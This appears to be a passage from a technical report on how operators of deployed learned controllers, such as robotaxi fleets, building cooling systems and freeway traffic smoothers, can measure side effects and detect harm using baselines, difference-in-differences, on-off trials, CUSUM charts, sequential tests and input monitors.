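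The article also dates Waymo's start in San Francisco to June 2024, but *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) dates Waymo's full-time commercial service there to August 2023. The "before" year may therefore include several months of robotaxi service. Whichever date is used, these city totals would hardly change whether Waymo's cars were safe or dangerous, because the cars make up such a small share of traffic.

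A second baseline is a similar place without the controller. Fuel prices, holidays and bad weather affect both places, so their effects largely cancel out. But no two places are quite alike, and operators choose where to launch for reasons that may affect the result, such as fast-growing demand.

The third comparison is with the same place when the controller is switched off. This keeps the streets and the people the same, but it works poorly for effects that take months to appear or fade. The operator also has to decide what "off" means. A building still needs cooling, so "off" usually means going back to the old controller. For a robotaxi fleet, it could mean taxis with human drivers, private cars or a bus.

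### How AI researchers score side effects

Researchers who study side effects in simulated worlds face the same choice. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A learned program called an agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it no points, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

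To score the damage, SafeLife runs a copy of the level without the agent for as many steps as the agent took. It then runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and maps how often each square holds a green cell in each version. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by $d$ squares counts as $\tanh(d/5)$, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and a cell that disappears counts as 1.

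Wainwright and Eckersley explain why they didn't choose a simpler baseline. The right-hand column gives the flaw they identify, and the middle column gives the nearest equivalent on a road.

| Baseline | Equivalent on a road | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | Counts from before launch | Every natural change counts as a side effect |
| A single run in which the agent never acts | An estimate of traffic had the controller never run | It doesn't suit chaotic worlds, and an agent penalised for differences may undo its own useful work |
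| What would happen if the agent stopped acting now | Switching the controller off | Stopping may be dangerous, as when a driver lets go of the wheel |

The score is used only for testing, as an operator would use an oversight metric. An agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

*Attainable utility preservation* does put a penalty into training. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it on SafeLife. They don't tell the agent which cells matter. They penalise it for changing how well it could pursue other, arbitrary goals:

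$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i$ is the value the agent could still achieve on goal $i$ after an action, $n$ is the number of such goals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent breaks something useful for many goals, its $Q$ values change and it loses reward.

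In most of the tests, a single goal was enough, and a neural network generated it from random exploration. On the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 27.8% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. The figure was 63% on a more crowded board and 39% on a board where new cells appeared at random. The penalty was least effective when the task was to remove red cells, where the figure was about 75%.

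Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for any difference from the starting state. The agent caused few side effects on boards where nothing else moved. On the board with random growth, which is much more like a busy road, it wandered about and usually earned no reward, because the board kept changing whatever the agent did.

Neither method transfers directly to a road or a building. A city can't rerun a past day without its traffic controller, the way SafeLife can rerun the same world without the agent. An operator also may not know which streets to watch, whereas SafeLife's designers knew which cells to check.

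Attainable utility preservation requires an agent that has learned what it could achieve after each action. In these experiments, the agent first took 100,000 random steps. In a cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes, those steps would take almost a year, and a building manager would probably not allow random control for that long. The penalty also depends on what the agent itself could still do. A freeway controller that has diverted trucks onto residential streets can still do everything it could before, so it might incur no penalty.

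### Difference-in-differences

An operator that can't replay the world can use a comparison street to estimate what would have happened. The method is called *difference-in-differences*:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{exposed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Suppose that trucks on a side street near a controlled exit rise from 40 to 90 an hour, while trucks on a comparison street far from the exit rise from 42 to 47. Based on the comparison street, about 5 of the 50 extra trucks would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is (90 − 40) − (47 − 42), or 45 trucks an hour.

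This comparison assumes that truck traffic on both streets would have changed by the same amount without the controller. Nobody can test that directly, because the controller was running. The operator can check whether traffic on the two streets rose and fell together in the months before launch, and whether anything else affected only one of them, such as a new warehouse or a closed bridge. Several comparison streets are better than one, since any single street may have had an odd month.

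The two streets should also carry similar amounts of traffic. If the comparison street had gone from 420 trucks an hour to 470, its growth would still be about 12%, but subtracting the 50 extra trucks would give an estimated effect of zero. If traffic tends to grow by the same percentage on both streets, the operator should compare percentages, which would again give an effect of about 45 trucks an hour.

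The estimate will be wrong if the controller also affects the comparison street. If it sends another 10 trucks an hour there, raising that street's count to 57, the estimate becomes (90 − 40) − (57 − 42), or 35, although the controller has diverted 55 trucks an hour in all. The estimate can also be too high. If a smoother freeway draws trucks away from the comparison street and lowers that street's count to 40, the estimate becomes 52. The comparison street therefore has to be too far away to be an alternative route but close enough to share the local economy.

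### Switching the controller on and off

An operator that can turn its controller off can measure the controller's effects without a second street for comparison. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which cars drove around a closed ring. Stop-and-go waves form in such traffic even when nothing blocks the road, and one automated car among 20 others smoothed them out. When its driver took over at the end, the wave came back. This is good evidence that the automated control had smoothed the traffic, because the road and the drivers stayed the same.

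The operator of a live system should switch the controller on and off many times, so that one rainy week doesn't skew the result. Alternating daily works well when activity follows a weekly routine. A week has an odd number of days, so if the controller is on one Monday, it is off the next.

The main danger is *carry-over*, when the effects of one period last into the next. Suppose the side street would have 45 trucks an hour if the controller had never run, and has 90 when it is on. Most truck drivers get used to the new route and keep taking it on days when the controller is off, so the count on those days is 80. The on-off comparison gives an effect of 10 trucks an hour, but the true effect is 45.

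Operators can reduce carry-over by discarding the data from just after each switch or by making the periods longer. The right length depends on what they are measuring. Water in a pipe may respond within minutes, but a driver's habits may take weeks to change. Longer periods leave fewer switches to compare, and each period is more likely to include an outside event.

### Learned cooling in two buildings

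Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used this design in cooling trials with the equipment company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy consumption.

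Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily, and the researchers discarded the data from the first two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by how much time the plant spent in it.

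*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. It notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

The trials alternated the two controllers by day, which protected the comparison from changes in the equipment. For example, cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger makes the chiller more efficient. If a company compared energy use before and after installing a learned controller, a cleaning at the same time would look like a saving from the controller. In these trials, both controllers would have benefited from the cleaning. The baseline was also fairly demanding, because engineers had already tuned the rule-based controller.

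However, the software retrained every day and its savings grew as the trial went on, so the percentages do not describe one fixed controller. Luo and colleagues suggest that the growth came from more training data, software fixes, or autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already close to full capacity, so neither figure necessarily holds for a whole year.

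The evidence on comfort is also indirect. The building managers had set 24 limits on sensor readings, and the learned controller kept to them about as often as the old one did. That is useful, but the results do not include complaints or a survey of the people in the buildings. They also omit water use. In some conditions, the controller saved electricity by working the cooling towers harder, which cool by evaporating water. Operators in a dry region would want to meter water use during the trial as well.

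### The 100-car test near Nashville

The traffic-smoothing test on Interstate 24 affected many more outsiders. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, researchers drove 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on a stretch full of sensors from 14 to 18 November 2022. CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* gives the aims as saving fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves and getting more traffic through bottlenecks. The project aimed to save fuel for every vehicle in the traffic, so its objective included the other drivers on the freeway. The outsiders were people on other roads and those living nearby.

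The later publications test different controllers in different ways, so they need careful reading. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which roadside cameras tracked the other vehicles around a single automated car in one of the four lanes. The automated car reduced both speed oscillations over time and speed differences among vehicles.

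Waves can also fade by themselves, so a finding like this needs a baseline. The traffic ahead of the car is a sensible one because a car has little influence on vehicles far in front of it, but a wave may already be fading when the car reaches it. The car used an explicit feedback rule that the researchers designed, so the result shows that smoothing is possible on a real freeway but doesn't show that a learned controller achieves it.

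*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concerns learned controllers and reports fuel savings of more than 15% in traffic with large waves. That figure comes from numerical tests, not from the 100-car test. More field experiments in autumn 2025 led to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026).

Cameras beside a freeway can't show what happens on parallel roads. They also record movement, not fuel use, so researchers have to use the speeds of other people's cars to estimate how much fuel they burn. And five days is too short for commuters to notice that the freeway has improved and start using it more. That extra traffic could cancel some of the benefit.

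### Do robotaxis add to traffic?

In July 2026, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* stated that Waymo's cars spend "nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty" than Uber and Lyft cars. This differs from the original finding, which comes from a report by a transport research programme at Hunter College in New York and by Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving and shares a parent company with Streetsblog.

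Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 total miles for each mile with a passenger, 14.8% more than the 1.49 for New York's Uber and Lyft fleet. The difference in empty miles is larger, at 0.71 against 0.49, or about 45% more.

The finding is also a projection for New York, where Waymo had no public service, and nobody measured congestion. Streetsblog (2026) reports that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if no other taxi trips disappeared. If they instead replaced Uber and Lyft cars carrying the same passengers the same distances, the two ratios imply an increase of only about 38,000 miles, so the estimate varies almost eightfold with the choice of baseline.

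The result also depends on which human-driven fleet and which months the comparison uses. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ratios or shares.

| Fleet | Share of miles without a passenger | Total miles per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft in New York | 33% | 1.49 |
| Uber and Lyft, from an earlier estimate that Abdelhalim cites | Over 40% | Over 1.67 |
| Waymo in California, as used in the July report | 42% | 1.71 |
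| Waymo in California, August 2023 to December 2025 | 46% | 1.87 |
| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | 48% | 1.92 |

The July report's figure for Waymo would be at most about 3% worse than the earlier estimate. Based on the latest figure, from Hubbard, Waymo's cars would drive about 29% more than New York's Uber and Lyft cars to carry passengers the same distance.

Waymo replied that its empty driving was decreasing. Abdelhalim's analysis of 86 million miles that the company reported to its California regulator partly supports this, as empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025. But the share of all miles driven empty had settled at 43% to 45% from mid-2025, and the latest figure is higher.

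Waymo also argued in Streetsblog (2026) that California can't stand in for New York, because cars in a denser city don't have to go as far to reach the next passenger. That criticism is fair, but kerb space in New York is scarce, which would increase empty driving. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked. Open Plans calculates that if they could park for only 33% of that time, they would drive 37% more empty miles. It is therefore unclear whether the California data overstate or understate empty miles in New York.

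To find out whether robotaxis slow traffic, researchers would need travel times on the same streets before and after a launch, and on similar streets elsewhere. An unplanned interruption in service might also help, but less so if its cause also affects traffic. Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles in June 2025 because of civil unrest, which presumably disrupted ordinary traffic as well.

The same report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, uses professional drivers as its baseline for safety because it argues that robotaxis would mostly replace them. These drivers' vehicles have serious or fatal crashes at one-fourteenth of the rate of the average New York vehicle. Waymo's cars had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than this professional fleet, but 1.5 times its rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The report acknowledges that Waymo hasn't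 driven enough miles to settle the comparison. Asking whom a robotaxi replaces is reasonable, but comparing Waymo's national figures with New York's taxis mixes the effect of the driver with the effect of the city.

### How far away and how long after

Even with a good baseline, an operator can miss a side effect by measuring too small an area. In the diesel case, every metric covered only the controlled road.

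Measuring a larger area can hide a local effect. If 45 extra trucks an hour use one street, a count for that street will show them, but they will be too few to notice in a citywide total of 20,000 vehicles. A practical approach is to list the places where people or vehicles could go instead, measure each one separately, and add places farther out until the effect fades.

The operator can check the boundary by comparing losses with gains. If the freeway exit loses 60 trucks an hour and the side street gains 45, the operator should look for the other 15. They may have gone to a street without a counter, or some of the trips may have stopped.

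Choosing when to measure raises a similar problem. SafeLife continues to measure effects after the agent has finished because they can grow long after its last action (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*). On a road, drivers may take weeks to change their routes, and a shop that loses its passing trade may take a year to close. But the longer the operator waits, the more other things will have changed. It should therefore measure several times, for instance after a week, three months and a year, and keep measuring the comparison streets throughout.

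### Separate results for each group

An average can improve while outcomes get worse for one group. For example, a city's learned traffic-light controller might give a main road longer green lights and make buses on the cross streets wait.

| Group | People | Change in journey time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the main road | 900 | 3 minutes shorter | 2,700 minutes saved |
| Bus passengers on the cross streets | 100 | 12 minutes longer | 1,200 minutes lost |
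| Everyone | 1,000 | 1.5 minutes shorter on average | 1,500 minutes saved |

The average journey is 1.5 minutes shorter, but each bus passenger loses four times as much time as each driver gains. Whether that is acceptable is a political question, which the council can't consider if it sees only the last row.

An average can also improve because a group has left. If 90 cars travel at 60 mph and 10 trucks at 40 mph, the average speed is 58 mph. If the trucks go elsewhere, the average rises to 60 mph even though no car is going faster. The operator should therefore report how many people or vehicles are in each group as well as how each group fares.

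The groups should separate people whom the controller might affect differently. Luo and colleagues split their energy savings by weather and demand, which showed the conditions where the controller saved least. To find out who bears the discomfort, they would have needed to split the results by type of occupant. In the mixed-use complex, a slightly warmer room might not bother a shopper who stays for ten minutes, but it could matter a lot to a patient in the clinic. Small groups give noisy figures, so the operator also needs a way to tell a real loss from chance variation.

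A deployed system can affect workers who compete with it, as well as customers and bystanders. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A survey of Waymo's passengers would not have revealed this. But the analysis compares the present with the past, and drivers' earnings also depend on tourism, fares and the number of other drivers. Comparing them with drivers in a similar city without robotaxis would better show how much of the loss Waymo caused.

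## Telling a real change from noise

A robotaxi fleet that blocks an average of four emergency vehicles a week will block two in some weeks and seven in others, even if nothing about the software or the streets has changed. An operator that investigated every bad week would waste most of its effort, but it could miss a real deterioration if it ignored them all. The operator needs a rule, set in advance, for when a series of readings should raise an alarm.

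### A weekly limit and a running sum

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as investigating any week with more than 10 incidents. If incidents are independent and average 4 a week, chance alone will produce such a week about once every seven years. But if the average doubles to 8, about 82% of weeks will still have 10 incidents or fewer. The rule also treats each week separately, so several bad weeks in a row won't trigger an investigation unless at least one exceeds the limit.

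A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from week to week:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\ S(t-1) + x(t) - k)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the count in week $t$, and $k$ is an allowance that the operator subtracts each week. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of low counts can't offset later high counts. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit, $h$.

The allowance lies between the normal average, $\lambda_0$, and the average that the operator fears, $\lambda_1$. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula, which for a feared doubling from 4 to 8 works out as

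$$k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln \lambda_1 - \ln \lambda_0} = \frac{8 - 4}{\ln 8 - \ln 4} \approx 5.77$$

While the average stays at 4, the sum tends to fall by about 1.8 a week and remains near zero. If the average doubles, the sum tends to rise by about 2.2 a week. The table shows five weekly counts.

| Week | Count | Count minus 5.77 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.77 | 0 |
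| 2 | 7 | 1.23 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.23 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.23 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.23 | 10.9 |

With a limit of 8, the alarm goes off in week five, although no week had more than 10 incidents. The next table compares the rules over the long run, again assuming that incidents are independent. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
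|---|---|---|
| Any week above 10 | 7 years | 5.4 weeks |
| Any week above 11 | 21 years | 8.9 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 8 | 27 years | 4.5 weeks |

The CUSUM is worse at detecting a change much smaller than the one it was designed to detect. If the average rises from 4 to 5, the new average is still below the allowance of 5.77, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes a similar problem with weekly tests of a new childhood vaccine. The tests gave opposite results depending on whether the researchers looked for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. If the true increase is 20%, the data fit "20% higher" better than "no change", but they also fit "no change" better than "doubled". The team's statistician, Martin Kulldorff, therefore developed a test called MaxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. An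 operator can also run two CUSUMs on the same count, one for small increases and one for large ones.

### Setting the limit

The operator sets the limit according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. In the example, raising the limit by 1 roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection of a doubling by only about half a week. With a limit of 6, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about every seven years, as the fixed limit of 10 does, but would detect a doubling in under four weeks.

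*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes two ways to express the tolerance for false alarms. The operator can choose an average time between them, such as five years, or cap the chance of one over a fixed period. The average can be misleading, because a chart that averages five years between false alarms still has about an 18% chance of one in its first year.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, prefer to cap the chance of a false alarm. They simulate many series in which nothing has changed, record the highest value the sum reaches in each, and set the limit so that only, say, 1% of these values exceed it. In their simulations of German hospitals, the best chart for a common problem at a large hospital caught over 99% of deteriorations within a year. At small hospitals, with about seven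 relevant patients a year, most deteriorations set off no alarm in that time, because there were too few events for any limit to detect them reliably.

An operator can also set several limits. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests yellow, orange and red alerts that would occur by chance once in every 20, 50 and 100 readings. With weekly readings, a false yellow alert would occur about every five months and a false red one about every two years. A yellow alert might only prompt someone to watch more closely, while a red one would require an immediate response.

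All these calculations assume that the operator knows the normal average. Suppose its only data from before launch are 80 incidents over 20 weeks. Its best estimate is 4 a week, but the true average could plausibly be as high as 4.8. To keep false alarms as rare as planned even then, it would have to raise the limit from 8 to about 15, and it would take about three weeks longer to detect a doubling to 8 incidents a week. Heidema and colleagues found that when analysts ignore this uncertainty, the chart gives false alarms more often than intended in 40% to 60% of cases.

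### Watching many metrics at once

Testing more metrics produces more false alarms. Suppose an operator tests 50 independent metrics every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a week with no false alarms is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so about 92% of weeks will have at least one. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will soon stop investigating alarms.

A common correction divides the 5% by the number of metrics. Each metric then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week returns to about 5%. But the operator will miss more real harm. For a count that averages 4, the alarm level rises from 8 incidents to 12. If the average doubles, 55% of weeks will have at least 8 incidents, but only 11% will have at least 12.

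Ranking metrics by severity makes it easier to detect increases in the worst harms. If the operator tests only the five most serious metrics each week, it can allow each a 1% chance of a false alarm. The alarm level for the same count is then 10, and a doubling would trigger the alarm in about 28% of weeks. The operator can review the other 45 metrics every quarter, but an increase in noise that keeps residents awake might then go unnoticed for three months. Those residents might also disagree with the ranking.

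Heidema and colleagues provide a real example of this trade-off. They applied CUSUM charts to cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. Each chart had a three-year baseline followed by seven years of monitoring.

| Charts | Alarms | Real outbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that ignored uncertainty in the baseline | 26 | 14 | 12 |
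| Limits that allowed for it | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The stricter limits avoided 11 false alarms but missed five outbreaks that the looser ones had caught. Which limits are better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A public travel warning can damage a country's economy, so the stricter limits make sense there. If a false alarm only means that an engineer has to watch ten videos, the operator should probably accept the looser limits.

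A much larger system in England's hospitals tracks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. It sets each CUSUM limit to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. The 154 hospital trusts have almost 19,000 charts between them, so chance alone could produce up to 19 alerts a year. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year.

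Most of the alerts therefore probably had a cause other than chance, though not necessarily poor care. The regulator pursued 154 of the alerts from 2011 to 2013. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and thought failings might have affected patients in 25%. Without similar reviews of departments that had no alert, it is hard to know how much the alerts helped to find bad care.

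The system was also slow. A median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its limit and the letter to the hospital, and investigations that reviewed patients' notes took a median of a year. A more sensitive chart might save a few weeks, but the operator of a similar system would gain more by getting the data and the letter out faster.

### Looking at the data every day

Testing a single metric repeatedly also produces false alarms. After a software update, engineers may compare the new version with the old one every day. If they run an ordinary 5% test on the accumulated data at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with further tests.

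*Sequential tests* let engineers check readings as often as they like while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one kind as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next reading will be unusual. The reading's p-value, $p$, is roughly the share of reference readings that are at least as unusual. In a simple version, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by $1.5 - p$. An unusual reading with a $p$ of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, while a very ordinary one with a $p$ of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

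If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever has $c$ dollars is at most $1/c$. An alarm set at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the test runs. Twelve readings in a row with a $p$ of 0.02 would set it off.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests to catch faulty software before a full release. In such a *canary test*, a company gives a new version to some users at random and stops as soon as the data show a problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for counts of events such as errors. A robotaxi company could put an update in a random 5% of its cars and compare their hard stops with those of its other cars. This would not reveal harm that takes months to develop.

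Because a sequential test allows repeated looks at the data, it requires stronger evidence at each look than a test designed for a single look, so it needs more data to detect the same harm. If the company replaces the software every month, a slightly harmful version may be gone before the test can detect the harm.

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 vaccine studies that used near-real-time monitoring. The reviewers work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, but they discuss missed harms as well as false alarms. They warn that a high threshold can hide a real risk, and that early results may not last. Monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix at first indicated a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but this did not persist. Only six of the 18 studies followed up with a more careful analysis.

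Late records can also make recent counts look too low. Some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for the data to become nearly complete. Without a similar wait, an operator that relies on fire-department reports could mistake a backlog of paperwork for an improvement.

### Monitors that watch the controller's inputs

An *input monitor* checks whether the readings that reach a controller resemble those in its training data. It doesn't need reports of harm, so it can raise an alarm before anyone gets hurt.

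*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a building controller trained on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March, the weather was much warmer than in the training data, and the controller failed to cool the room as expected in the afternoon. A simple check of the outdoor temperature against the training data would have flagged the unfamiliar conditions.

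In the same project, the source of heat inside the room also changed in mid-January, so a model fitted to earlier data no longer predicted the room's behaviour well. A weather check would have missed this problem, because the room could respond differently even to familiar weather.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data that can represent a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An input monitor detects when patients become much older than those in the training data. It misses a new microbe that makes children sicker, because the patients' ages don't change. WATCH therefore also compares the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. It can adapt to a harmless change, such as an increase in young adults with low, predictable risk, without raising an alarm.

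But checking predictions would not help with most side effects, because the controller does not predict the harm. Monitoring inputs can also miss harm, because an input monitor detects unfamiliar conditions and a controller can do harm in familiar ones. In the diesel case, the controller's inputs did not include trucks on Emeryville's streets. Trucks leaving the freeway made it emptier, but light traffic was probably familiar from training. The controller had also slowed trucks since its first version, so there was no later change for a monitor to find.

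Monitoring the reward doesn't fill this gap either. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a sequential test for a falling reward that was often far more powerful than standard tests, but in the diesel case the reward would have risen as the trucks left.

Recent tests of monitors on realistic systems are promising but narrow. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on the servers of an automated parking service. After a software update, processor use, which had stayed between 22% and 52%, began swinging between zero and almost 100%. The monitor raised an alarm about ten minutes later. It could have done so sooner, but to avoid false alarms it waited until three detectors agreed. The test covered only one update and measured the computers,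 not the cars or the people around them.

Other researchers apply CUSUM to the driving itself. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds up a car's errors in predicting how other vehicles will move. Three versions of the method took 3, 5 and 8 readings to detect an unfamiliar scene. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that using separate limits for different modes detected unfamiliar scenes faster than using a single limit, without causing more false alarms. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that a third monitor recognised new objects and unfamiliar behaviour, but the researchers have not yet measured how often it fails.

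Even a small false-alarm rate can be impractical for a monitor that runs all the time. *EvoEye* (2026) compares monitors for Apollo, a widely used automated driving system, with limits chosen for false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. If a monitor made ten independent checks a second, a 1% rate would mean six false alarms a minute. The rate in service may also differ from the target, so *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, uses the rate measured on new data. It also judges an alarm by whether the robot still has time to do something useful. A monitor could have an excellent detection rate but prevent no injuries if it recognised every unseen pedestrian half a second too late.

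Input monitors can also react to harmless changes. Temperature sensors in a cooling plant drift over time, and Luo and colleagues note that recalibrating them causes a large, sudden change in the readings. The operator should therefore record maintenance work alongside the data.

A monitor can miss a slow change if it keeps adding new readings to the set it uses for comparison. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that readings taken after a change gradually make the new conditions look normal, which weakens the evidence of the change. Resetting the baseline to the previous month's average causes the same problem. Comparing new readings with a fixed reference set avoids it.

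### Version, place and season

An incident rate can change because the fleet is driving in different places. Suppose robotaxis have 2 incidents per 100,000 miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. If downtown driving rises from 20% to 50% of the fleet's miles, the overall rate rises from 2.8 to 4, even though the cars are no worse in either place. A shift toward the suburbs could hide a real decline in safety.

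Seasonal variation can make a CUSUM raise false alarms and miss real changes. Suppose a count averages 6 a week in winter and 2 in summer, and the operator uses the yearly average of 4 to set the allowance at 5.77. An ordinary winter would probably set off the alarm, while a doubling in summer, from 2 to 4, would go almost unnoticed. The operator can instead set each week's allowance at 1.44 times that week's expected count, or about 8.7 in winter and 2.9 in summer. The operator should make the same adjustment when the fleet drives more miles. The English hospital system goes further by comparing each patient's outcome with a risk of death predicted from the patient's characteristics, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.

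Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. Davis and his colleagues first found that a newer whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the older one, contrary to earlier studies. But the recorded rate of seizures had been rising anyway, probably because health plans had become better at collecting data. After they adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

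The software version recorded with each reading must cover more than the trained policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists the monitor's limits, the planning software and the safety rules among the parts that can change. During the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues several times changed the code that turned the controller's decisions into equipment commands. If energy use had jumped after one of these changes, engineers who tracked only the learned policy would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

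Frequent updates leave little data for each version. The heating controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) learns every night from data it collects every five minutes, so a version that lasts one day produces only 288 rounds of readings. Operators of such systems should keep one running sum for each major release and another that continues across releases. The per-release sums can help link a sudden change to an update, while the continuous one can detect harm that builds up over many versions.

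### When one event is enough

Some events are so severe that waiting for a statistical test would be irresponsible. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) considers a car that is allowed one severe outcome per 10 million simulated tests. A car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of no severe outcomes in 10 million tests and a 26% chance of two or more. Neither result would settle whether the car meets the standard, but on a real road two severe outcomes could mean two deaths.

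A single event can also be strong evidence. If the safety case implies that a certain failure should happen once in 100 years of fleet operation, the chance of seeing it in the first year is about 1%, so one such failure that year is enough reason for the operator to question the safety case.

How the event happened matters too, because a fleet's cars usually run the same software and may all repeat a mistake in the same situation, whereas one human driver's strange mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to make it. So it was sensible for Zoox to issue a recall after one of its cars drove into an active emergency.

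An operator should list such events before launch. For a robotaxi, the list might include any death or life-changing injury, a car that keeps moving with a person trapped beneath it, a car that fails to stop when commanded, and a failure that recurs after the company has announced a fix. The last would have applied in Austin, where Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix.

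After every fatal crash, the operator should save the logs and review them within hours. If the review finds a fault that other cars could repeat, or can't rule one out, the operator should stop those cars from driving in the conditions of the crash until engineers have fixed it. The operator need not stop the whole fleet each time, since that could put passengers back into more dangerous cars. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would be in about one fatal crash every quarter, and in some of these another driver would have hit a stopped robotaxi.

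## Revising the metrics after deployment

After an incident, an operator may find that none of its metrics registered what the controller did. The operator then has to fix the metrics as well as the controller. Metrics can also stop working without an incident, so the operator needs a routine for revising them.

### The review cycle

The Reward Report template by Gilbert and colleagues ends with a maintenance section, which has three entries. The *reporting cadence* sets how often the designers revisit the document, and why. The *update triggers* are events that call for an earlier review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. The *changelog* records what the designers changed, when, and what prompted the change.

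Fixed review dates are useful because some problems don't trigger a review. The right interval depends on how often the harm occurs. If a fleet blocks four ambulances a year, officials who meet every six weeks, as in the diesel example, will see about one new case every two meetings. That is too few to judge a trend, but they can still check whether the sensors work, whether anyone has changed a definition and whether the controller now operates somewhere new. A yearly review can look at the rare harms.

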